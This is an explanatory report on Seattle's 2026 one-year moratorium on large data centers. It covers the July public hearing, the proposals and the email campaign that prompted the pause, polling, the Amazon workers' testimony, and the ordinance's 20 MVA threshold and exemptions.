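# Seattle's pause on large data centers and the July 2026 call to keep it

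## What did Seattle residents ask for in July 2026?

At a City of Seattle public hearing on Wednesday 15 July 2026, residents asked the city council to keep its moratorium on large data centers, and some asked it to ban data centers for good. Data centers are buildings that house computers and networking equipment for storing and processing data. The moratorium is a one-year legal halt on permit applications. The council voted for it on 9 June, after news broke in April that four companies wanted to build five very large data centers on the city utility's grid.

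MyNorthwest's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026), a local news report from that afternoon, is the fullest account of the testimony. It says nearly every speaker urged the council to keep the restrictions, citing environmental concerns. It does not give the number of speakers or quote anyone in favor of data centers. "Nearly every" suggests that at least one speaker disagreed, but the report does not include that person's name or argument. The council took no vote.

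The City Council's five-member Land Use and Sustainability Committee probably held the data center hearing, though press reports say the City Council did. The city clerk's record, Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026), shows that this committee handled the moratorium bill and backed it 5–0 before the full council passed it 9–0. The committee had also scheduled a hearing on another bill for Wednesday 1 July at 9:30 a.m., according to Seattle City Council's *We need immediate action to build more housing and protect the environment* (2026). The data center hearing was on the same weekday at the same hour. Both descriptions may be correct. The committee's agenda for 11 May, in tldrgov's *Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (2026), carried a notice that the session also counted as a City Council meeting, run under committee rules.

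City leaders heard the testimony at a hearing that the council was legally required to hold. The council had passed the moratorium as an emergency measure and waived the public hearing that the city's code would normally require first. State law allows this but requires a hearing afterwards. Section 5 of the emergency law, the City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026), therefore committed the council to a hearing within 60 days of adoption, which meant by early August. Under that section, the hearing was meant to take public testimony and consider adopting further findings. MyNorthwest wrote that city leaders heard the testimony "as they consider extending" the moratorium, which gives the wrong idea of why the hearing was held.

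A law's findings are the statements of fact on which the council bases it. The June ordinance opens with its findings, including that several companies had shown interest in building large data centers in Seattle, that such buildings can make enough noise and heat to harm their neighbors, and that the city needed time to work out its rules. Testimony on 15 July could have led the council to add findings, but not to extend the moratorium that day. An extension was not urgent, because the moratorium had been in force for about five weeks and had about eleven months left.

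Seattle City Council's first announcement of the bill, *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle*, had already told the public about the 60-day requirement. MyNorthwest was right that the city still has a larger choice to make between renewing the pause, writing permanent rules and prohibiting new AI data centers. On the morning of the hearing, KIRO 7's *Seattle City Council holds public hearing on future of AI data centers* (2026) explained more exactly that people could tell the council whether they approved of its decision and what they wanted the ban to look like in future.

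### What the speakers wanted

The main demand was to keep the pause. It required the least of the council, which only had to leave its own law in place. One speaker supported it with an argument that applies beyond the pause, saying that land, water and energy are finite and that the city should allocate them according to public priorities. On that view, paying its bills in full is not enough to justify a data center, because the city might have wanted the electricity for something else.

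Another speaker took nearly the opposite position, saying that data centers should pay for new renewable power and for the grid improvements they make necessary, "or we should ban them." A developer with enough money could in principle meet that demand. Seattle has already gone part of the way. In the same month, the city adopted new terms for data centers that ask for 10 megavolt-amperes or more of new or expanded service. According to Seattle City Light's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026), the utility's explanation of the policy, these customers pay rates that reflect the cost of the additional power they need and must accept full financial responsibility for the infrastructure. The speaker's demand was stricter in one respect, because City Light's summary doesn't include a requirement that the data centers pay for new renewable power.

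A third request was for residents to help decide how much gets built. One speaker said residents should have a voice in what AI infrastructure is needed, and that community conversations should then determine how much data center capacity to build. The work plan attached to the city's ordinance, a list of studies and draft rules with deadlines, requires city departments to consult neighborhood groups, tribes, unions, environmental organizations and the industry about a framework for community benefits. That gives residents a say in the conditions for allowing a data center, but not the power to cap capacity that the speaker wanted. The process the speaker described could also end in approval for some data centers, so this request may conflict with the call for a ban, even if the same people in the room applauded both.

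The speaker who called for a ban was worried about new data centers "in South Seattle at Tukwila." The speaker said they would expose neighbors to heat islands (built-up areas that stay hotter than their surroundings) and to more air, water, noise and light pollution. The speaker concluded that the only way to protect communities and meet the state's climate goals was "to ban data centers entirely." Before the moratorium passed, the Seattle Medium reported that South Seattle neighborhoods have historically had more pollution and heat exposure than the rest of the city.

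But Tukwila is a separate city just south of Seattle, so Seattle's moratorium does not apply there, and neither would a permanent ban in Seattle's zoning code. Seattle's electric utility does serve part of Tukwila. The permanent ban was the strongest measure anyone asked for, but it would not, by itself, affect the buildings that most worried the speaker who proposed it.

Another speaker came close to asking for a ban, saying the city's studies should leave room for the conclusion that buildings of this size "simply aren't aligned with our climate goals" and give the community too little in return for the resources they consume. A coalition that included the climate group 350 Seattle had taken much the same position in a letter that Food & Water Watch, an environmental organization, published before the vote. The coalition wanted a moratorium so that the city could consider under what circumstances,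 if any, new data centers would do it more good than harm. The qualification "if any" matters because the work plan tells the departments to find standards that avoid, minimize or mitigate the effects of data centers, and a department could do that without ever asking whether Seattle should have them at all.

People who come to City Hall at 9:30 on a weekday morning are not a random sample of Seattle residents, but their lopsided testimony fits national polling. In a March Gallup survey, which GeekWire cited in its coverage of the Seattle bill, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their local area, and nearly half (apparently of all Americans, not just of those opposed) were strongly opposed. City Light reported that the mayor and council had received thousands of emails, the vast majority against new data centers. None of these figures comes from a poll of Seattle residents,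 and people who oppose a data center nearby may not support a permanent citywide ban.

Opponents of the moratorium made their case elsewhere. The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion piece published in August, called the measure symbolic politics with real costs and complained that the city that gave the world cloud computing was treating its "digital plumbing" as a public enemy. It also reported that Debora Juarez, the councilmember who chairs the committee on parks and City Light, had said she would halt AI and data center development entirely if she could. The people asking for a ban therefore had at least one sympathizer on the council, though her remark fell short of proposing a bill.

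### The Saturday protests

MyNorthwest reported that community members planned to rally in Olympia, the state capital, at 1 p.m. on Saturday, 18 July, as part of a nationwide protest against new data centers and the tax incentives for them. The report did not name the local organizers.

Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported in June that Amy Kremer had called the nationwide protest. Kremer is a longtime figure in the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement that emerged in 2009, and helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. She complained that politicians in Washington, D.C. were ignoring the conservative base and serving large technology companies. Kremer also co-founded HumansFirst, the group that coordinated the protest.

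On the day, opponents held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). Texas had the most, with 18. Many protests were small. About a dozen people came in Atlanta, about a dozen in Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in the desert heat of Imperial County, California. Organizers told Reuters that attendance in some places was lower than they had expected, although HumansFirst said it was thrilled. Reuters gave no national total and did not mention Olympia, so its report can't be used to confirm whether the Washington rally went ahead as planned or how many people came.

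The moratorium was the one thing nearly everyone at the Seattle hearing agreed on, but Kremer and some of the other nationwide organizers told Reuters that they do not support moratoriums on data center approvals, such as the one New York State had adopted. The groups involved in the nationwide protests asked for openness in the development process, protection of resources and health, well-paid union jobs and other local benefits, and some means of holding developers to their promises. The 142 protests are therefore better evidence that dislike of data centers crosses party lines than that the protesters support what Seattle did. Reuters also saw cross-party dislike in its June poll with Ipsos, in which a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction and only 14% said they would support a data center for technology firms' AI projects in their own community.

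A later protest in Washington State matched the Seattle testimony more closely. Washington AI Resistance organized a statewide day of action for Sunday 4 October and, in its appeal *MORATORIUM NOW*, demanded a moratorium and "real regulation" of data centers and AI. KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026) listed four planned events in Seattle, including one at the University of Washington. The Daily Chronicle's *Amazon’s Walla Walla data center plan sparks tension between protesters, local officials* (2026) reported that more than 400 people took part at 19 places across the state. That averages a little over 20 people per place, so the movement is widespread in Washington but its street protests are not large.

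### Data centers, City Light and the units of power

Data centers differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more, but speakers at the hearing talked about them as a single category. Much of the argument in Seattle depends on which size people mean.

The owner of a colocation data center rents out space, power and cooling to many customers, who bring their own computers. Seattle has had these for years. Councilmember Eddie Lin, the moratorium's main sponsor, pointed out in Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026) that the city's smaller colocation facilities process data for 911 call centers, hospitals, universities and cancer research. A hyperscale data center is a very large one built for a single cloud or AI company's computing. A colocation data center can also be very large, since the term "colocation" describes who uses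 the building rather than its size. The moratorium applies according to electrical capacity, regardless of who owns the computers inside.

KIRO 7, citing an online map, reported 59 data centers in Seattle. The council's ordinance mentions "several smaller scale data centers", all of them downtown. Neither source explains how it counted. The map might list several operators in one building or include sites in the suburbs, so 59 is not a reliable count of data centers as large as those that drew people to the hearing.

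The city owns Seattle City Light, the electric utility that would have to supply any new data center, so the council that writes Seattle's zoning rules also votes on electricity rates. City Light also serves parts of Tukwila, Burien, SeaTac, Shoreline, Renton and several other places. As Sundberg (2026) observed in *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash*, this gives Seattle's politicians a second way to influence data centers in the region. City Light says that demand in its area has been roughly flat for years and that it expects a rise even without new data centers, as people switch to electric cars and electric heating.

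The debate involves two units, the megawatt and the kilowatt-hour. A megawatt (MW) is one million watts, or a thousand kilowatts (kW), and measures how fast a building uses electricity at a given moment. Utilities bill for energy, the amount of electricity used over time, in kilowatt-hours. A building that draws a steady 1 kW for a year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, because a year has 8,760 hours.

A megavolt-ampere (MVA) is the unit in which engineers rate the capacity of electrical equipment. It is the voltage multiplied by the current. In an alternating-current system some of the current may flow back and forth without doing useful work, yet the cables and transformers still have to carry it, so engineers size them for the whole flow. The relation between the units is

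megawatts = megavolt-amperes × power factor,

where the power factor is a number between 0 and 1. One MVA therefore delivers at most one MW. At a power factor of 0.95, 20 MVA delivers 19 MW. For most purposes in this debate a reader can treat the two units as nearly equal.

The moratorium applies to data centers with a capacity above 20 MVA, while City Light's higher rates start at 10 MVA of new or expanded service. The five projects that started the controversy had a combined maximum demand of 369 MW, an average of about 74 MW each, which is far above both thresholds.

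### Why the comparisons with homes disagree

Few people have a feeling for a megawatt, so officials and reporters translate it into homes. Their translations differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Electrical load | Homes | Load per home | Over a year, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle City Council | 369 MW | 300,000 | 1.23 kW | about 10,800 kWh |
| KIRO 7 and The Seattle Times | 20 MVA | 16,000 | 1.25 kW | about 10,950 kWh |
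| Seattle City Light | 10 MVA | 2,000 | 5 kW | about 43,800 kWh |

The table treats one MVA as one MW. City Light estimates on its page that 10 MVA would power 2,000 homes, but at the council's rate it would power about 8,000. At City Light's rate, the five proposed data centers would use as much power as about 74,000 homes, rather than the council's figure of 300,000. In a city of 800,000 people, 300,000 homes is a very large share of the total.

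The figures probably differ because the first two rows use a home's average demand and City Light uses something like its peak. A typical American household uses 10,000 to 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 1.2 kW, which is almost exactly what the council's figure implies. City Light's 5 kW is too high to be an average, since hardly any ordinary home uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours a year, but it is plausible as a peak. An electric water heater alone can draw more than 4 kW while it runs, and on a cold morning the heating and the stove may be on as well. Utilities also have good reason to plan for peaks, because they must build lines and substations for the worst hour of the year. City Light does not explain how it arrived at 2,000 homes, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

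The council's figure of 300,000 homes is also flawed, because it divides the data centers' maximum demand, 369 MW, by a home's average demand, which pushes the number of homes up. If, for illustration, the five data centers ran at an average of 70% of their maximum over the year, their average demand would be about 258 MW, the same as that of 210,000 homes. Comparing peak with peak, at City Light's 5 kW per home, gives the 74,000 homes above. The council's figure holds only if the data centers run at full power around the clock.

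The comparison of averages is the right one for speakers worried about how much energy the region must generate or buy over a year. But peak demand matters for whether the grid can cope on the coldest evening in January, and by that measure a data center looks smaller relative to a neighborhood of electrically heated homes than the council's figure suggests. Even by City Light's lower conversion, an average project among the five would still have drawn as much power as nearly 15,000 homes at peak demand.

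## How did Seattle come to pause large data centers?

The Seattle Times made the five proposals public on 10 April 2026, two months before the council acted on them. Greg Kim reported in *Five large data centers eyed for Seattle* that the data centers' combined maximum demand of 369 MW was roughly a third of what the city uses on an average day. At full capacity, they could use nearly ten times as much power as the city's 30 existing data centers.

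City Light would not tell Kim who the four companies were or where they wanted to build because it had signed nondisclosure agreements. Mayor Katie Wilson learned of the plans from the newspaper, she told The Guardian for *Seattle, home to Amazon and Microsoft, poised to pass moratorium*. By then, the city's utility had sent the companies estimates of what the grid upgrades would cost.

Most of the names came out within days. In MyNorthwest's *Seattle AI data center boom could strain power supply, raise rates*, City Light executive Andy Strong identified three of the companies: Equinix, a data center company; Prologis, a real estate trust that invests in warehouses and other logistics buildings; and Tukwila-based Sabey, which builds and runs data centers for multiple tenants. City Light did not name the fourth company, which had already canceled its plans. Microsoft and Amazon each said it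 wasn't them. Strong added that the other three could be working with large technology firms, so it was still unclear whose computers would fill the buildings.

The exact sites stayed secret for longer. In late April the Daily Journal of Commerce reported that a civil engineering firm had filed plans for a four-story data center, nominally valued at $220 million, at 3625 First Avenue South. The firm did not name its client, and residents could not tell whether this was one of the five.

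Sabey withdrew on 30 April. It had asked for 68 MW at its existing Tukwila campus, according to Government Technology's *Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition*, a reprinted Seattle Times story. Sabey said it knew about the debate in Seattle but blamed "internal design constraints", so opposition may not have been the reason it withdrew. Three proposals from Equinix and Prologis remained, totaling 249 MW. By subtraction, the company that City Light never named had wanted about 52 MW.

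Sundberg reported that two of the three remaining sites were in SoDo, an industrial district south of downtown, and the third was in Tukwila. Including Sabey's campus, at least two of the five "Seattle" data centers would have been outside the city limits.

All of the plans were at an early stage. City Light was conducting a "cluster study" to work out how it might supply the proposed buildings and very roughly what that would cost. Strong called the designs "very preliminary, very speculative". Kim also reported that, according to market analysts, data center operators propose many more projects than they build, probably to shop around for the best terms. The companies had another two or three months to decide whether to apply for service. The 369 MW was therefore the most that the companies had asked about, and a forecast of what they would build would have been lower.

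### The email campaign

The opponents were already organized when the story broke. Since the previous autumn, the climate group 350 Seattle, an activist group called Troublemakers, and the Seattle chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America had been holding public discussions about AI in Seattle and helping people elsewhere in Washington fight large data centers. In April the three groups joined forces and asked supporters to email the mayor and the council.

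Supporters could use a ready-made online letter, 350 Seattle's *No New Data Centers in Seattle*. Its main demand was a moratorium, but it also urged city leaders to say no "to these proposed data centers, and to any future ones", which is closer to a ban. 350 Seattle also mistakenly wrote that the five proposed data centers would need 30 times the energy of the existing ones. The Seattle Times had reported nearly ten times. The group may have confused the multiple with the number of existing data centers, which is 30.

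KIRO 7's *Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* (2026) reported that more than 37,000 emails had arrived in about 30 hours. Evan Sutton of Troublemakers told FOX 13 Seattle that the count had passed 54,000 by Saturday 18 April (*Seattle mayor responds to growing concerns surrounding data center proposals*). KIRO 7 published its lower figure two days after that, but the figure was probably several days old. More than half of the eventual total came within about a week of the campaign's launch, and growth then slowed. The count was 93,270 on 20 May, according to 350 Seattle's spokesperson Ben Jones, and councilmembers spoke of more than 98,000 on the day of the final vote.

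The 98,000 emails almost certainly came from fewer than 98,000 people. Councilmember Eddie Lin's office told the Guardian in early June that he had received more than 10,000 emails from local residents in favor of the moratorium. The campaign targeted ten people, the mayor and all nine councilmembers. If each supporter's letter went to all ten and the organizers counted every copy, 10,000 supporters would produce 100,000 emails, close to the reported total. Neither the campaign nor the city has explained the count, so this is an inference, but it is hard to see how else Lin could have received only about a tenth of the emails.

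On that reading, roughly 10,000 people took part, a little over 1% of the city's population. That is still a lot for a question of zoning and electricity supply, but Lin probably overstated the number by saying, in Seattle City Council's announcement of the vote, that the council had heard from "tens of thousands of residents." The form letters also don't show what the other 99% thought, because the campaign provided no letter for people who disagreed.

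### What the polls add

The closest thing to a poll of Seattle is DHM Research's *DHM Panel Washington* (2025), a survey of 500 Washington residents from November 2025, five months before the proposals became public. It found that 55% supported developing data centers in the state and 32% opposed it. When asked about a data center in their own area, 46% were in support and 43% were opposed. The margin of error was 4.4 percentage points.

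King County, which contains Seattle, was one of the two regions of the state most supportive of data center development, according to DHM Research's *Opinions on AI, Data Centers, and Energy in Washington State*. Its residents were also among the most likely to want data centers to pay more for electricity than households and other businesses do, with a little over 60% in favor. Only about 145 respondents lived in King County, so its results could easily be off by eight points.

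The March Gallup survey got a very different result, with 71% of Americans opposing an AI data center in their area and only 27% supporting one (Jones, 2026). Part of the gap probably comes from the questions. Gallup asked about a data center "to support artificial intelligence", while DHM first told people that data centers are essential for streaming and internet searches as well as AI. Local opposition can also vary a lot between polls taken at about the same time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) measured it at only 49% in a national survey that ended in March.

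When Annenberg repeated its survey between mid-June and mid-July, local opposition had risen by 12 points, to 61%. The Washington poll was therefore probably out of date by the time the council voted.

Polls have found more consistent support for pausing data centers than for keeping them out. Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026) described a poll of nearly 7,000 Americans by Milltown Partners, which advises AI labs and technology startups and so had little reason to look for support for a pause. Respondents were about evenly split on a data center near their home, with 38% in support and 34% opposed, but they favored a moratorium on new construction by 49% to 16%. VanderHart (2026) reported in August that DHM found two-thirds of voters in neighboring Oregon supported temporarily blocking new AI data centers. A majority of Seattle residents probably supported the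 moratorium too. The polls are much weaker evidence that a majority wanted the permanent ban in 350 Seattle's letter.

### From the mayor's first statement to the vote

City leaders responded within days. On 18 April, Mayor Katie Wilson wrote in *Statement on data centers* (2026) that Seattle had "not authorized nor permitted" any new data centers and that her team was looking at long-term policies, "including exploring a moratorium". News reports generally credit her with the idea, but Sutton told FOX 13 that councilmembers Lin and Alexis Mercedes Rinck had said about two days earlier that they were exploring a moratorium.

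Lin, Debora Juarez and Council President Joy Hollingsworth announced their legislation on 30 April, a moratorium and a resolution asking city departments to study the effects of data centers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Seattle Considers 365-Day Data Center Moratorium*, Juarez had already been working on the resolution for several months, so she began before the public knew about the five proposals. Wilson issued another statement on 1 May, calling for an analysis of data centers' economic impacts, and the council later wrote that request into the moratorium's work plan.

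The bill reached the council on 19 May. The next day two committees discussed the legislation, and more than 50 residents spoke in favor of the moratorium and none against. Their worries included electricity bills, water, pollution and jobs. Neil Patel, a technology worker and board member of the Georgetown Business Association, argued that a well-designed data center needs so few people on site that any property it occupies stops providing jobs. Both committees approved their measures unanimously on 3 June, after about 30 more people commented, most of them worried about electricity and water.

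The full council passed the moratorium 9–0 on 9 June. More than 50 people testified that day, and GeekWire reported that none spoke in favor of data centers, which means neither Equinix nor Prologis sent anyone to defend its project. Many speakers said the moratorium did not go far enough. Some people testified more than once, so adding the totals for the three days would overcount the opponents. Wilson signed the ordinance on 11 June, 62 days after the Seattle Times story.

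The council members voted unanimously but held a wide range of opinions. Juarez made her remark about halting AI and data center development on 9 June, to cheers from the audience. But when the council first discussed the legislation, she had said she guessed the council would not want businesses to think it had no interest in AI. And in the council's written announcement of the vote, she stressed that the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers". The simplest explanation is that she would personally like to go much further than she thought the council would.

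Lin wanted rules that prohibit "mega data centers" unless they can be made economically and environmentally sustainable and benefit everyone. Hollingsworth was more neutral, saying data centers can bring a city both negatives and positives. GeekWire reported that she told the 20 May hearing, "We're not trying to hinder growth in our city."

No councilmember argued for the five proposed hyperscale data centers, but Councilmember Bob Kettle defended the ones Seattle already had. He distinguished the proposed buildings from "traditional data centers", including one downtown that he said heats half a dozen nearby buildings and supports the city's police, fire and medical responders. The council unanimously adopted his amendment to the resolution, which added government, healthcare and education's reliance on existing data centers to the list of topics to study.

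These people could all support a moratorium because they did not have to agree on what should follow it. The Guardian reported that the activists asked for a year's pause instead of a ban because more people would support it and it might have the same result. Ben Jones said the data centers were unlikely to be built if investors lost their enthusiasm for AI during the year. Asked whether there was any world in which Seattle would want a large data center, Wilson said the answer was "unclear".

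### The Amazon employees who testified

Three Amazon employees, Darius Irani, Patrick Schloesser and Liesl Wigand, gave some of the most closely watched testimony at the committee meetings on 3 June. They belong to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, which has pressed the company on environmental issues for years. They asked for regulation of data centers and AI, not a ban.

Schloesser, a software engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, said the company was reportedly spending $200 billion on capital in 2026, mostly on data centers and AI, but had laid off 30,000 corporate employees in eight months. Fortune (2026) quoted his conclusion that "Big Tech is desperate to build as much compute capacity as it can". Other members of the group returned for the final vote and asked the council to add renewable energy requirements and labor protections.

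The following week, an Amazon human resources employee called each of the three to a separate video meeting about their testimony. According to their lawyers' complaint, Amazon told all three that the investigation could lead to discipline, and told one that this could include dismissal (Carrier Management, 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg story). The lawyers sent the complaint to the Seattle Office for Civil Rights on 18 June and asked it to investigate. Irani called the meeting a private interrogation in which the same questions came "over and over" (Halverson, *Amazon employees say they were interrogated over data center comments*).

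Amazon responded that employees are free to talk about their working environment but may not speak as representatives of the company without following certain procedures. Its spokesperson, Margaret Callahan, said a closer look had suggested that the three might have testified "in their capacity as Amazonians" rather than as private individuals. She said Amazon did not tolerate retaliation and had no plans to fire them, but might still take action if it found they had violated its policies.

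Both sides seem to have overstated their case about what the three workers said. The workers' lawyers wrote that the three "made no mention of their employer". But The Center Square, a news service, reported that Schloesser identified himself as an Amazon Web Services engineer, and he also spoke of "the leaders at my company". According to *3 Amazon Workers Say They’re Under Investigation for Speaking Out*, the workers introduced themselves as members of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a name that includes their employer's. But saying where you work is different from speaking for your employer, and few listeners could have mistaken a complaint about Amazon's layoffs for the company's official position. Amazon said it had no plans to fire anyone, but that doesn't answer the lawyers' objection, which was to the investigation itself. They said it had subjected the three to intimidation.

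Amazon had little direct stake in the vote. Callahan told The Center Square that the company had no plans to build data centers within the city limits, and GeekWire noted that neither Amazon nor Microsoft operates any there.

### Was Seattle the largest city to do this?

The Guardian called Seattle the largest US city yet to consider a moratorium on large data centers, and CoStar, a real estate news service, wrote after the vote that it would become the biggest city to ban data center development. GeekWire wrote only that Seattle was "among the largest", alongside Minneapolis, Denver, Baltimore and Indianapolis.

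Indianapolis, which is on that list, has more people than Seattle and so appears to disprove the claim, but its zoning commission did not enact a binding moratorium until 19 August, according to Blanchard (2026). In May, the city's council had only passed a nonbinding resolution recommending that the commission adopt one, as Axios' *The City-County Council passed a data center moratorium. Here's what's next* (2026) explained.

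The claim was wrong because Charlotte, North Carolina, a larger city, had paused new data centers the day before Seattle's vote. Charlotte's council voted unanimously for a 150-day moratorium on Monday 8 June, and the city immediately stopped accepting applications for new data centers, as the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms. Charlotte had an estimated 964,784 residents in July 2025, WSOC-TV reported from Census Bureau figures, while Seattle had 784,777, according to KIRO 7's *Census 2025*.

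More than 70 cities and counties already had temporary or permanent bans on data centers when Seattle's council voted, according to a hedge fund's database cited in The Seattle Times' *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash* (2026). Seattle may still have been the largest city with a binding pause of at least a year until August, when Indianapolis adopted one that runs through 2027.

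## What does the moratorium stop, and what does it let through?

Seattle's moratorium stops anyone from applying to build a data center with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA) inside the city. Developers can still apply to build smaller ones, and owners of existing data centers can still apply to expand them by up to 20 MVA. The moratorium also doesn't stop two large projects that reached the city's permit office before it began.

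| Project | Effect of the moratorium |
|---|---|
| New data center above 20 MVA | Stopped |
| Expansion by more than 20 MVA | Stopped |
| New data center of 20 MVA or less | Still possible |
| Expansion by up to 20 MVA of a facility operating on 11 June 2026 | Still possible |
| Large project that vested before 11 June 2026 | Still possible |
| Data center outside the city limits | No effect |

A project vests when its developer gains the right to have the city judge it by the rules in force on a particular date, usually the date of a complete application.

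The moratorium can stop at most two of the five proposals that caused the alarm in April, the ones in SoDo that were still under consideration when the council voted.

### What counts as a data center

Seattle's Ordinance 127447 added a definition of "data center" to the land use code, with three conditions. The facility's main use must be to house and run computer and networking equipment and to handle digital data. Its capacity must be more than 20 MVA. It must also generally need uninterruptible power supplies, which keep computers running when the grid fails, and supporting equipment such as cooling systems, backup power and batteries.

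Almost any building full of servers would meet the conditions about use and backup power, so in practice the 20 MVA threshold decides which projects the moratorium stops. Oddly, this means a 15 MVA building full of servers is not legally a data center in Seattle. Unlike the moratorium, the definition has no end date, so it will stay in the code until the council changes it. Councilmember Eddie Lin has said the city needs to come up with "permanent definitions."

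The council did not define "capacity", which can be measured in more than one way. Many data centers install duplicate transformers and power supplies so that one set can fail without shutting down the computers. A building whose computers need 12 MVA might therefore have 24 MVA of equipment, and whether it exceeded the threshold would depend on which number the city used.

Under Section 7 of the ordinance, such questions should at least come up early. The council told the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (SDCI), which handles building and land use permits, to change its checklist so that a land use application is complete only if it states the project's electrical capacity in MVA. The applicant supplies the number, and the council included no procedure for checking it. But the owner would still have to ask the city's utility for the electricity, so a large understatement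 would be hard to hide.

### What the city can no longer do

Under Section 2, nobody can file an application for a data center above the threshold, and the city cannot accept, process or approve one. The ban on filing matters because a developer in Washington can often lock in the current rules by filing a complete application. If the council had halted only approvals, companies could have spent the year filing applications and then built under the old rules.

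The moratorium covers all zones in the city. It applies to new buildings, expansions and changes of use, such as turning a warehouse into a data center. It also applies when the data center is only part of a project, so a developer could not avoid it by putting 30 MVA of servers on the lower floors of an office tower.

Some supporters of the moratorium disliked the ordinance's finding that data centers contribute to economic growth by giving businesses access to "much-needed processing and storage capacity" (Finding B). According to tldrgov's transcript of the committee meeting on 20 May, one speaker called this a misunderstanding encouraged by technology companies, saying that the newer data centers exist to run large language models and not to store data. Another objected that nobody knows whether the AI industry will be profitable in the long run. The council kept the finding and also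 included one that the city wants to support the data needs of existing businesses, public safety agencies, hospitals and schools, which helps explain why it let existing facilities grow.

### The emergency powers and the dates

RCW 36.70A.390, a section of the state's growth management law, allows the council to adopt a moratorium before holding a hearing. (RCW stands for the Revised Code of Washington.) The official text, Washington State Legislature's *Moratoria, interim zoning controls* (2023), requires the city to hold a hearing within 60 days and to adopt findings of fact that justify the moratorium. If the city has not adopted findings before the hearing, it must do so immediately afterward. Seattle's council had put its findings in the ordinance, so it had met that requirement before anyone testified on 15 July.

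A moratorium under this law can normally last six months, or up to a year if the city develops a work plan for related studies. The city can renew it for six months at a time. Without Seattle's work plan, which gives city departments a list of tasks, the moratorium would have run out around 11 December 2026.

The council adopted the ordinance on 9 June and held the hearing 36 days later, well within the limit. As an emergency measure, the ordinance needed a three-quarters vote, or seven of the nine council members, and took effect when the mayor approved it. Mayor Katie Wilson signed it on 11 June, according to Seattle City Council's legislative record. The moratorium lasts 365 days from then, so it expires on 10 or 11 June 2027, depending on whether the signing day counts as the first.

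The council also exempted the moratorium from the environmental review state law would otherwise require, on the grounds that it had to act too quickly to complete one. The exemption covers only the moratorium, so an individual data center project may still need its own review.

### How much could existing data centers grow?

The most disputed part of the ordinance is the exemption for facilities that were operating on 11 June 2026. Any of them may apply to add up to 20 MVA, whatever its current size. A 5 MVA facility, for example, could grow to 25 MVA.

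Lin sponsored the exemption, which 350 Seattle did not support. Krieg's *Seattle Bans Construction Of New Large Scale Data Centers* quotes the group's spokesperson, Ben Jones, as saying that the exemption "invalidates a large amount of what this moratorium was meant to accomplish." The exemption is in the ordinance itself, so it binds the permit office, although Krieg described it as an amendment to the resolution that accompanied the moratorium.

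Krieg also reported a "doomsday scenario" described by Adam Willems, the news editor of CHUM News, in which existing data centers would add 600 megawatts (MW). The calculation is simple:

30 data centers × 20 MVA = 600 MVA, or at most 600 MW.

The 600 MW figure is a correct upper limit for 30 facilities that each expand once, but it is far too high as a forecast. It is well over the 369 MW that the five proposed data centers might have used, and more than half of the 1,100 MW that Seattle uses on average.

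The 30 existing data centers are small. The Seattle Times reported that the five new ones could use nearly ten times as much power, which implies that the existing ones use roughly 40 MW in total, or a little over 1 MW each. To reach the 600 MW, their owners would have to increase their combined use about sixteenfold, and they would need customers, money and space for the equipment all at the same time.

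They would also need Seattle City Light to supply the power. Under the utility's new terms, an owner who asks for 10 MVA or more pays higher rates and has to wait until the power supply and infrastructure are in place. An owner could avoid those terms by asking for just under 10 MVA. If all 30 did that, they would add slightly less than 300 MVA, about half the critics' figure.

Most of the 30 data centers may not be in Seattle. At a committee meeting on 11 May, Councilmember Alexis Mercedes Rinck asked council staff how many the city had, and nobody could give a definite answer, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Inside One of 18 Data Centers Operating in Tukwila Industrial Park* (2026). The Emerald checked the website Data Center Map and found at least a dozen in Seattle and 18 in a single industrial park in Tukwila.

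Those two numbers add up to 30. That could be a coincidence, but The Urbanist also placed the roughly 30 data centers in the Seattle area, which is larger than the city. If only a dozen are inside the city limits, the exemption allows 240 MVA of growth (12 × 20), not 600. That is still about two-thirds as much as the five proposals that caused the alarm.

The dozen is a minimum, though. CoStar wrote that Seattle has dozens of smaller colocation facilities, including a TierPoint data center in the Queen Anne district. That location seems to conflict with the council's finding that all of the city's existing data centers are downtown. The council seems to have written the exemption without a reliable list of the buildings that could use it.

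The moratorium never applied to the 18 facilities in the Tukwila park, so they do not need its exemption, and Seattle's zoning does not prevent any of them from expanding by more than 20 MVA. Seventeen of them report a combined maximum capacity of 80 to 113 MW, an average of about 5 to 7 MW each. The combined capacity is more than the roughly 40 MW that all 30 data centers appear to use, probably because data centers rarely run at full capacity.

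### Could an owner expand twice?

The council exempted "an application" to expand a facility by no more than an additional 20 MVA, but did not limit each facility to one application or cap its total growth during the year. Read literally, the exemption would let an owner apply for 20 MVA in the autumn and another 20 MVA in the spring.

The city could reply that "additional" means in addition to the facility's capacity on 11 June 2026, so all expansions would count toward the same 20 MVA. This reading fits the purpose of the moratorium better, since it would be strange for the council to forbid an expansion of 40 MVA but allow the same expansion in two halves. The council could have settled this by adding the words "in total." If an owner managed to apply twice, the 600 MVA would no longer be an upper limit.

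A newly built facility cannot use the exemption, because it was not operating on 11 June 2026. Someone who opened a 19 MVA building during the moratorium could not apply to enlarge it to 25 MVA.

Existing owners have a reason to apply before the moratorium ends, even if they do not need the space yet, because a complete application could fix the rules for their expansion before the council adopts permanent and possibly stricter ones. The exemption may therefore encourage some owners to apply early, though probably not for anything close to 600 MVA.

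### New data centers below the threshold

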